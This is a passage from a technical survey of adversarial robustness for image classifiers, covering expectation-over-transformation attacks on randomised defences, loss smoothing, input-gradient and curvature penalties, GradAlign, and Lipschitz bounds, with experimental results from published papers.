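∇ₓ E[L(θ, t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(θ, t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(θ, tⱼ(x), y)

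where t is the random operation, E is the average over its possible outcomes, and t₁ to t_k are k independent draws. When the noise is inside the network, the attacker averages over draws of the network instead. PGD with EOT computes this average at every step and then uses its signs as usual.

Suppose one component of the average gradient is 0.01 and the noise in a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.05, five times the true value. Averaging k draws divides that standard deviation by √k. The last column of the table shows the rise in loss from a single FGSM step, as a share of the largest possible rise, if all the pixels are equally noisy. A pixel with the wrong sign lowers the loss by as much as one with the right sign raises it, so the share is 2p − 1 when a fraction p of the signs are right.

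| Draws averaged | Remaining noise | Chance of the right sign | Share of the largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 58% | 16% |
| 25 | 0.01 | 84% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 98% | 95% |

More steps can't fully replace more draws per step. For example, suppose PGD uses one draw per step and a step size of ε/4, and the loss has the same slope throughout the allowed region. Each pixel then moves in the direction that raises the loss 58% of the time and in the opposite direction 42% of the time, and the projection stops it at the limits. It keeps moving back and forth between them, spending more time on the side where the loss is higher. The rise in loss settles at about 47% of the maximum, whether the attack takes 100 steps or 10,000. With 25 draws per step, it settles at about 94%. PNI's accuracy could therefore have levelled off after 40 steps even if noisy gradients were its only protection.

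### Defences that fell to averaging

Stochastic activation pruning sets some of each layer's activations to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Its designers tested it with a single step along the gradient, which is a weak test when that gradient comes from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws per step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero that made gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

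Another defence randomises the input. It rescales a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 black frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack used a small set of fixed combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on ImageNet images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible, but EOT needs only a few new ones at each step to estimate the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, counting an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

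PNI was harder to judge because it came with adversarial training, which gives real robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) compared adversarially trained networks with and without PNI, using a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 4/255. EOT averaged 25 draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. It makes no difference to networks without noise.

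| Network | Clean | 10-step PGD | 10-step PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.12 | 50.94 | same |
| ResNet-50, PNI in weights, one λ per layer | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| ResNet-50, PNI in weights, one λ per weight | 79.76 | 63.40 | 48.00 |
| ResNet-50, PNI in activations, one λ per layer | 82.08 | 55.12 | 42.64 |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.04 | 27.24 | same |
| DeiT-S, PNI in weights, one λ per layer | 68.77 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

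In its default form, PNI seemed to raise ResNet-50's robustness by almost ten points, but when the attack used EOT, PNI lowered it by more than six. All the other versions that Popovic and colleagues tested were also less robust than the network without noise, both at this perturbation size and at 2/255. PNI did raise clean accuracy. A likely reason is that noise also weakens the attack used in adversarial training, so the network trains on milder adversarial examples, which usually gives higher clean accuracy and less robustness.

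Parametric noise injection (PNI) passed the five-point check for obfuscated gradients because noise weakens FGSM and PGD alike, so PGD is still stronger than FGSM. White-box attacks are also still stronger than transfer attacks, and larger perturbations still do more damage. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding to the check an expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attack, which averages gradients over many noisy runs.

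Some evaluations test noisy networks only on adversarial examples made for a network without noise. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) made adversarial examples for an undefended ImageNet network, then gave them to versions with noise in the input, the weights or both. Noise in the input alone worked best. But this only tests whether noise disrupts adversarial examples not designed to withstand it. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested several noise-based defences and found that averaging away the noise helps even attackers who see only a model's outputs.

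### When the loss itself is rugged

EOT gives a good estimate of the gradient at one point, but that gradient may be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Suppose that, as one input value x changes, the loss is

2x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

If x increases by 0.031, the first term adds 0.062 to the loss, and the ripple can change it by at most 0.02 either way. But the slope is 2 + 10 · cos(1000x), which is negative at about 44% of points. An attacker who computes the gradient a thousand times at one of those points will get the same wrong sign every time.

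The remedy is to average over nearby points. In this example, 16 random points around x, spread with a standard deviation of 0.05, give the right sign about 87% of the time. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, built this into PGD. Their attack uses the gradient

(1/mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓ Lⱼ(x + rᵢ)

where r₁ to r_m are random Gaussian shifts of the input and L₁ to L_n are the losses under n draws of the network's own noise. In effect, the attacker follows a blurred copy of the loss. The amount of blur matters. If the shifts are too small, the ripples remain, and if they are too large, the gradients come from images too different from x to be informative. A standard deviation of 0.05 worked well on normalised images.

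Weight-covariance alignment is a defence that adds correlated noise to the network and learns the correlations during training. Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, smoothing reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6% and PNI's from 31.4% to 13.7%.

Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested the two kinds of averaging separately, using ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The SE-SNN defence adds noise only in the second-to-last layer.

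| Defence | No averaging | 16 draws at one point | 16 nearby points | 16 draws at each of 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 50.6 | 49.1 | 48.7 | 34.8 |
| SE-SNN | 46.6 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 72.0 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 53.3 |

They concluded that EOT and smoothing solve different problems and work best together. The table alone doesn't prove this, because the combined attack uses 256 gradients per step and the others use only 16, so some of its advantage could come from averaging away more noise. They also tried 32 draws alone and 32 nearby points alone. Neither matched the combination, but both used far fewer than 256 gradients.

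The results for defences without randomness are clearer. One such defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the output jumps whenever their ranking changes. Repeated runs at one point give identical gradients, so averaging over them with EOT can't help. Smoothing still reduced accuracy under 100-step PGD from 48.2% to 30.7%, so a loss can be rugged enough to mislead PGD without any noise.

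### Can randomness help in principle?

Randomness can still help a defender despite these failures. Suppose a defender has two classifiers, and an attacker can fool either one but never both with the same change to the input. The attacker always wins if the defender always uses the same classifier, but fails half the time if the defender tosses a coin for each input and the attacker has to choose a change before knowing the result. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example of this kind.

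*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) gives a general argument for randomising. The defender takes any deterministic classifier, works out the best attack on it, trains a second classifier to resist that attack, and then chooses between the two at random. This gives the attacker more options, because changes that fool the second classifier are also useful. But with suitable probabilities, the mixture has a lower worst-case risk than the original classifier. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* adds that if both sides can randomise, it doesn't matter who commits to a strategy first, because the lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can force, at least to any desired accuracy.

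The benefit of choosing between two classifiers at random depends on how different their weaknesses are. If the same change to an input fools both, the random choice gives no protection. Adding noise to a single network tends to produce many similar networks, and attacks transfer easily between them. That is why a single averaged gradient could defeat activation pruning.

When the noise is fresh, the attacker still can't know the next random draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied a defence that cleans up images with a random generative process, and found that the EOT gradient had an average correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the specific draw the defence would use. The gradients for two different draws had an average correlation of 0.08. An attacker with a single attempt is therefore at a disadvantage compared with one who knows the random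 numbers.

Many attackers can try again, however. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a random classifier gets an input right with probability p, it gets it right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.9 and N = 10, that is 35%. An attacker who needs only one mistake, such as to get one harmful file past a filter, can submit the same input repeatedly. Against the coin toss between two classifiers, the attacker needs two attempts on average. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help.

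Lucas and colleagues then asked whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker with one attempt. They made three published random-noise defences deterministic by using the same noise for every input. One defence, which refines a noisy input with a trained energy function, was almost equally robust with random or fixed noise. For another, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, the random and fixed versions converged at about five copies.

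The third, which removes the noise with a diffusion model, kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between just three noise patterns restored the full 88%. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness came from the deterministic cleaning step. The 21-point difference between fresh and fixed noise could be a real benefit of randomness, or the attack may have handled changing noise badly, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

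### Training gradients to disagree

The theory suggests that giving the random versions of a network different weaknesses would work better than plain noise. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tried this on ImageNet in *DRIFT*, placing four small image filters in front of an existing classifier and using one at random on each run. Training keeps the predictions accurate but penalises the filters when their input gradients point in similar directions.

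Without this penalty, the defence kept about 76% accuracy on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, when the attacker ignored the filters, but only 8.47% under an adaptive attack, which takes them into account. With the penalty, it kept 56.74% under an adaptive attack. Guesmi and Shafique report a higher figure, 64.17%, for EOT combined with BPDA, but that was a weaker test because BPDA approximates derivatives that can be computed exactly for these filters.

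An adversarial example made for one filter is provably unlikely to work on another if the two filters' gradients differ enough. However, an EOT attacker targets all the filters at once. The table shows that DRIFT's accuracy fell steeply as the attacker averaged more draws. The table also includes DIGN, a CIFAR-10 defence from November 2026. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | ε | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | 30 draws |
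|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 | – |
| DRIFT, ViT-B/16 | 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 | – |
| DIGN without its final filter | 8/255 | 74.90 | – | 70.33 | 68.67 |
| DIGN with its final filter | 8/255 | 80.49 | – | – | 79.67 |

If DRIFT picks each of its four filters equally often, an attacker may be able to skip sampling and get the exact average gradient by computing one gradient per filter. This takes less computation than five random draws, which miss at least one filter 77% of the time.

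In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) froze the weights of an adversarially trained network and inserted small trainable functions before each activation. They trained these functions on adversarial examples, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the image. After training, they added an edge-preserving filter that smooths the noisy image 50 times. The complete defence kept 76.11% accuracy at ε = 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, compared with 46.99% for the original network. That would put a small network, trained without extra data, slightly above the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench.

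Ye and colleagues found that the gradients from different noise draws were almost perpendicular. The average cosine between them was 0.00095, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average was 0.43 for the original network with noise simply added. They measured this without the final filter.

A cosine this low means that the attacks may have used far too few draws. If the gradients have similar lengths, the noise in a single gradient is about 32 times as large as the average gradient. If this ratio holds for every pixel, 20 draws give the right sign only 55% of the time and 30 draws 57%. Getting 84% of the signs right, as in the earlier example with 25 draws, would take about 1,000 draws. The accuracy of the filtered version levelled off after ten draws, but this is weak evidence that ten were enough if all the tested numbers were too small.

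The same measurement could also indicate real robustness. If the average gradient is tiny, a linear estimate implies that no single small change can raise the average loss much. Two other attacks gave similar results. A gradient-free attack left accuracy at 75.69%, and examples built with the noise switched off left it at 75.81%. However, the gradient-free attack averaged only 20 runs for each score, so noise may have weakened it too.

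The tests without noise suggest that training did not make the underlying function smoother. With the noise off and no filter, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.38%, almost ten points below the original network's. Simply adding noise to the original network also lowered its accuracy, to 39.04%. As with PNI, any protection DIGN offers depends on noise being present during the attack.

Carefully structured noise might work better than plain Gaussian noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise to a network's internal activations along the directions in which those activations differ between clean and altered images. This worked better than unstructured noise against a wide range of attacks, although the results for one gradient-free attack didn't fit the pattern.

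An attack with 1,000 draws per step would be a much stronger test of DIGN. With 100 steps, it would need 100,000 gradients per image, which is a lot of computation for a whole test set but manageable for a few hundred images on a network this small. Athalye and colleagues argue that this extra computation shouldn't count in a defence's favour, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the network more robust.

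## Training the loss to be flat around each input

To flatten the loss rather than just make its gradient noisier, a defender can add a term to the training loss that penalizes large input gradients. But this penalty measures the slope only at the training images, and much of the later research is on controlling the loss a short distance away from them.

### The input-gradient penalty

By the straight-line estimate, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can raise the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. Training against that attacker therefore means minimising, approximately,

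L + ε ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The more common penalty squares the norm, which corresponds to a different limit on the attacker. Suppose the attacker may make a change δ of any length but pays a cost of ‖δ‖₂²/(4λ), so that large changes are expensive. The best direction is along the gradient, where a change of length s gains s‖∇ₓL‖₂ and costs s²/(4λ). The net gain is largest at s = 2λ‖∇ₓL‖₂, where it equals λ‖∇ₓL‖₂². Training against this attacker means minimising

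L + λ ‖∇ₓL‖₂²

Finlay and Oberman (2019) used an argument of this kind in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. They also showed that moderate curvature in the loss increases the penalty's multiplier but doesn't change its form. Squaring the gradient's length makes training concentrate on the images where the loss is steepest, because a gradient of length 2 adds 100 times as much to the penalty as one of length 0.2.

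To reduce the penalty, training has to know how the input gradient changes when a weight changes. For one input value x and one weight w,

∂/∂w (∂L/∂x)² = 2 · (∂L/∂x) · (∂²L/∂w∂x)

and the last factor is a second derivative. Double backpropagation computes it by running one backward pass to get the input gradient, then differentiating through that whole pass with respect to the weights. This takes more time and memory than ordinary training.

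Finlay and Oberman avoided it with a finite difference:

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ [ (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h ]²

Here d is the unit vector in the direction of the gradient, and h is a small step. Training treats d as fixed, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. On ImageNet, training with the penalty took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without it.

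### From double backpropagation to a defence

Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in the early 1990s to help networks perform better on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence on small images of digits, house numbers and letters. Networks trained this way held up well against FGSM examples made for other networks, and they generally did better than FGSM-trained networks when the perturbations were large. But Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that the networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks.

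They also ran an attack with no limit on the total change. The altered digits that fooled a penalised network often looked like the attacker's target digit, and people in a small study rated its mistakes as more reasonable than those of other networks. This suggests the attacker had to change something meaningful in the picture.

Networks trained with the same kind of penalty did much worse under stronger attacks in *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2018). On MNIST, their accuracy under a ten-step attack was 87.9% at ε = 0.1, 19.9% at ε = 0.2 and zero at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3/255, it was 19.1% under FGSM and 2.6% under the ten-step attack.

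One likely reason is that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the wrong labels become less probable, so it can be small while the logits are still steep. With two labels, if the logit difference has a slope of 100 and the wrong label has a probability of 0.001, the loss has a slope of only 0.1. Once an attacker has raised that probability to 0.5, the loss has a slope of 50. Training can therefore reduce the penalty just by making the network more confident about its training images.

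Yu and colleagues instead penalised the gradient of the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit, which doesn't contain a probability. This raised accuracy under the ten-step attack on CIFAR-10 from 2.6% to 50.1% at ε = 3/255. At ε = 9/255, accuracy was 17%.

### When a small gradient guarantees robustness

Finlay and Oberman worked out what else has to be true for a small gradient to protect an image. Let M(x) be the network's lead, meaning the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. Let ω(ε) be the furthest that the lead can fall below its straight-line estimate, for any input and any change up to size ε. No change of that size can alter the label if

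M(x) > ε ‖∇ₓM(x)‖ + ω(ε)

where the norm is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack. Suppose the lead is 0.7, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 10 and ε = 8/255. The straight-line estimate allows the lead to fall by 0.31, so the label is safe if ω(ε) is below 0.39.

The guarantee requires a small gradient, an accurate straight-line estimate and a large lead. Dividing every logit by 100 shrinks the gradient, but it also brings the probabilities so close together that the lead almost disappears.

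Nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a realistic network, since it is a worst case over all possible inputs. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, and the estimates were sometimes too optimistic. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the formula gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the error under attack, but their attacks produced an error of 58.7%.

Those attacks were fairly thorough. Finlay and Oberman ran PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary Attack and one other on 1,000 images, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The network with the stronger ℓ1 penalty had 91.0% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy of 81.5% at ε = 2/255 and 41.3% at 8/255. A network adversarially trained at 8/255 had 83.7% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy of 77.1% and 54.0%. The penalty was therefore better for clean images and small changes but almost 13 points worse at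 8/255, and training took 5 hours instead of 12. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points, which is correct at 8/255 for the network they adversarially trained at 2/255, but not for the one trained at 8/255.

Their ImageNet results were weaker. With an ℓ2 penalty, attacks at ε = 2/255 pushed the correct label out of the network's top five for 53% of images, and attacks at ε = 8/255 did so for 96%.

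### A flat point next to a steep slope

The second condition matters because a network can satisfy the penalty perfectly and still be easy to fool. Suppose the loss depends on a single input value x as

L = a · sin²(πx / 0.06)

and the training image is at x = 0. The slope is 52.4a · sin(2πx/0.06), which is zero at x = 0, so the penalty there is zero however large a is. But the loss reaches its maximum, a, at x = 0.03, just inside the usual limit of 8/255 (0.031). With a = 3, moving from 0 to 0.03 cuts the probability of the correct label from 100% to 5%.

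FGSM fails here because the gradient at x = 0 is zero, so it has no sign. PGD from a random starting point succeeds easily, because following the slope uphill from almost anywhere else leads to a peak. But in an image with thousands of pixel values, the loss can have ripples in many directions at once, and PGD can get stuck.

Real networks can have losses that rise and fall in this way. *SORA* examines a network that had suffered catastrophic overfitting during one-step training at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist changes of particular sizes but was still vulnerable to sizes in between.

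Finite differences help only a little. For ℓ∞ attacks, Finlay and Oberman spread a step of total length 0.01 evenly over all the pixels. On CIFAR-10, this changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.0002, less than a hundredth of 8/255. The difference therefore measures the slope very close to the image and can miss an increase in the loss further away.

### Penalising curvature

A more direct remedy is to penalise changes in the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* after finding that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. At ε = 4/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After further training on adversarial examples, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. The one-step attack was then almost as effective as the 20-step attack, as expected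 if the loss is nearly linear.

This is compatible with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. A straight loss is dangerous only if it is steep, and a curved loss that is gentle at the input can become steep a short distance away.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how much curvature matters when the loss is quadratic. Let g be the length of the gradient, c the rise in loss needed to change the label, and ν the greatest curvature. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network has length

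(g/ν) · [ √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 ]

With g = 1 and c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.25 when ν = 24. In practice the gradient points roughly in that direction. The average cosine of the angle between the two was 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

They therefore needed to penalise curvature in only one direction. Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of

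‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂²

where z is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the gradient's signs. The choice of h matters. In the sin² example, the gradients at 0 and 0.015 differ by 52.4a, so a step of 0.015 reveals the curvature. A step of 0.03 lands exactly on the peak, where the gradient is zero again, and the penalty misses the hill completely.

Training an ordinary network with CURE for 20 epochs gave 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 with a ResNet-18, and 41.4% with a larger network. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%. The larger CURE-trained network still had 41.1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% under a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its robustness. The CURE penalty needs two backward passes, whereas strong adversarial training typically needs about ten.

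### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the error of the straight-line estimate itself:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

In the sin² example, the straight-line estimate predicts no rise at all and the true rise is a, so γ = a. Unlike CURE, this measure covers the whole allowed region and doesn't depend on choosing the right step. The definition of γ also implies that

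| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ₓL(x) | + γ(ε, x)

for every allowed change δ. Qin and colleagues therefore trained on

L + λ γ(ε, x) + μ | δ*·∇ₓL(x) |

where δ* is the change at which the straight-line estimate is most wrong.

A small γ can limit the slope of the loss as well as its curvature, because cross-entropy bends as the logits change and so can't easily be both steep and straight. This isn't true of every function, since a steep straight line has γ = 0. Qin and colleagues showed that, if a certain quadratic approximation holds, |δ·∇ₓL| is at most about √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the correct label. With γ = 0.02 and p = 0.8, the linear part of the rise in loss is at most about 0.22. They still found that including the μ term worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

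Finding δ* requires a search, as adversarial training does, but a short one is enough. When Qin and colleagues used only two steps of PGD for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 and the strongest attack reduced accuracy to zero. With two steps and the γ penalty, accuracy under that attack was 44.5%. Adversarial training seems to need a longer search largely to prevent the network from learning a loss so curved that a short search misses harmful changes.

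On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, training with the penalty kept 47.0% accuracy on the first 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% against 69.2%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At ε = 16/255, both methods kept only about 6% accuracy, and clean accuracy was 13 points lower with the penalty than with adversarial training.

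### Keeping the gradients aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, used a similar idea to prevent the collapse of one-step training. FGSM finds the worst change if the gradient is the same throughout the allowed region, so they measured how much the gradient's direction varies. During one collapse, the average cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. In a network with only four filters, one filter was responsible. It had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small amounts of noise, and removing it raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

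Their penalty, GradAlign, is the average of

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is a random change with each value between −ε and ε. In the sin² example, take x just to the right of zero. The loss slopes the opposite way at about half of the nearby points, so the cosine averages about zero and the penalty is about 1. This is true for any value of a, because GradAlign ignores the length of the gradient. It therefore can't make the loss less steep by itself. It keeps FGSM accurate, and adversarial training with FGSM then makes the network robust.

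On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM training with GradAlign reached 47.58% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, and 44.54% under AutoAttack. FGSM training alone had 0.02% accuracy under the same PGD attack. FGSM training from a random starting point, a remedy that takes less compute, reached 42.80% under AutoAttack. At ε = 16/255, however, it collapsed completely, while GradAlign reached 20.56%. On ImageNet, FGSM training didn't collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255, and GradAlign did not improve robustness.

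The table compares the penalties on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, in per cent. The networks and attacks differ between rows, so each penalty is best compared with adversarial training in the same row. The figures for CURE come from Qin and colleagues, who retrained it with a better learning-rate schedule and a smooth activation function. Their results were much better than those of the original network, which kept 37.57% accuracy under a comparable attack.

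| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training, same test | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ1 gradient penalty | 90.98 | 41.31 | 53.98 | best of four attacks |
| CURE, retrained | 84.45 | 45.51 | 49.79 | aimed at each wrong label in turn |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.28 | 52.81 | 49.79 | aimed at each wrong label in turn |
| FGSM training with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 50.04 | 50-step PGD, ten restarts |

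Only the local linearity penalty did better than adversarial training. It is also the only one computed by searching the whole allowed region for the worst point.

GradAlign needs double backpropagation, which makes FGSM training about three times slower. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that aligning the logits instead of the gradients took half the training time and worked better. It also found that the alignment term could then be dropped, keeping only the noise added to the images.

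*SORA* makes a similar measurement with almost no extra computation. One-step training already computes a gradient before the FGSM step to build the adversarial example, and backpropagation through the altered image gives a second. In one run, the cosine between these two gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD and FGSM visibly diverged.

The method also uses the two gradients to choose its step size. Suppose the slope along the FGSM direction falls to a fraction v of its initial value over a step of length α. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, the loss peaks at a distance of α/(1 − v). With α = 8/255, the peak is at 16/255 if v = 0.5, but at 4/255 if v = −1, in which case the step went past the peak. The method keeps a running average of v and draws random step sizes up to the estimated peak, so the network can't learn to resist only one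 size of change. *SORA* reports that this consistently prevented collapse with the same settings on every dataset.

### Limits on the slope of the whole network

All these penalties act around the training images, and nothing guarantees that the loss will be as flat around new ones. A Lipschitz limit applies to every input. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If the logits have K = 1, the difference between any two of them can change by at most √2 times the length of the change to the input. A lead of 0.7 between the top two logits therefore guarantees the label against any ℓ2 change shorter than about 0.5. No attack can get round this, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker searches.

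A designer can enforce such a limit by controlling each layer separately. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The Lipschitz constant of a series of layers is at most the product of their individual constants, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1. A plain network therefore has a constant of at most 1 if no layer has a spectral norm above 1. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds that in networks built from such layers, the sum of the layers' curvature bounds is a bound on the curvature of the whole network, so it takes little computation to calculate and penalise during training.

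Clipping the spectral norm means finding the directions that a layer stretches by more than a chosen limit and reducing the stretch to that limit. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) developed an efficient way to do this for large networks. Unlike gradient clipping, spectral norm clipping directly limits how steep the network's function can be.

The guarantee is usually far weaker than the network's real robustness, because multiplying the layers' constants assumes that each layer stretches most in the same direction as the previous one. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With 20 layers that each have a norm of 1.5, the product is about 3,300.

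Even the exact Lipschitz constant would give too small a safe distance for most images, because it is the loss's steepest slope anywhere. Finlay and Oberman estimated the constant from sampled gradients of the loss instead of multiplying layers. For their most robust CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2 attacks, it implied an average safe distance of 0.30. Their formula with the local gradient and ω(ε) gave 0.50, and the attacks needed 0.81 to succeed. On ImageNet, the three figures were 0.26, 1.23 and 1.75. For ℓ∞ attacks, the estimate based on the constant was useless because it allowed an error of 100% at every perturbation size.

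ℓ∞ attacks are difficult for any ℓ2 guarantee. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a network with K = 1 would need a lead of about 2.5 between its top two logits. Raising all the logits to increase the lead would also raise K.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that lower Lipschitz constants make individual networks more robust but also make adversarial examples transfer more easily between networks. Combining several such networks therefore improves robustness less than expected, unless training also makes their layers respond most strongly to different directions.

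### Smooth activations and the ImageNet result

Until recently, most researchers thought the plain gradient penalty was much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) argued that the penalty had failed largely because of the networks' activation functions, the non-linear functions applied to the values inside each layer.

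They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with the loss

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225 corrects for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The penalty isn't squared, so it is the straight-line estimate of the damage an attacker can do, with 1.5 times the weight of the ordinary loss. The network never saw an adversarial example in training. The table gives its accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit, alongside that of the same network after adversarial training with three-step PGD.

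| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At ε = 4/255, the penalty reached 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for adversarial training. It needed five passes through the network per batch instead of eight, and took 63% as long. Ordinary training needs two passes, so the penalty still requires about two and a half times as much computation.

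The evidence against gradient masking is good. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised their success by only 0.02 points. The penalised network kept 63.6% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, but only 54% when PGD attacked it directly. Its accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as ε grew.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the role of the activation function by training three versions of a ResNet-50 in the same way. One kept the usual ReLU, and the other two replaced it with GeLU or SiLU, which are similar but have no sharp corner. The table gives accuracy in per cent, again under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

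| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

The choice of activation made a difference of 23 points with the penalty and only about one or two with adversarial training.

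The explanation lies in the second derivatives. Take a unit that outputs max(0, wx + b). Its slope with respect to x is w when wx + b is positive and 0 when it is negative. Changing b can switch the unit off and make the slope 0, but the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero on both sides of the switch. Double backpropagation therefore gives training no information about this effective way to reduce the penalty. With GeLU, the slope changes gradually as b changes, so training can use the slope's derivative to reduce the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue more formally that the gradient of a ReLU network isn't differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reduce a penalty on it.

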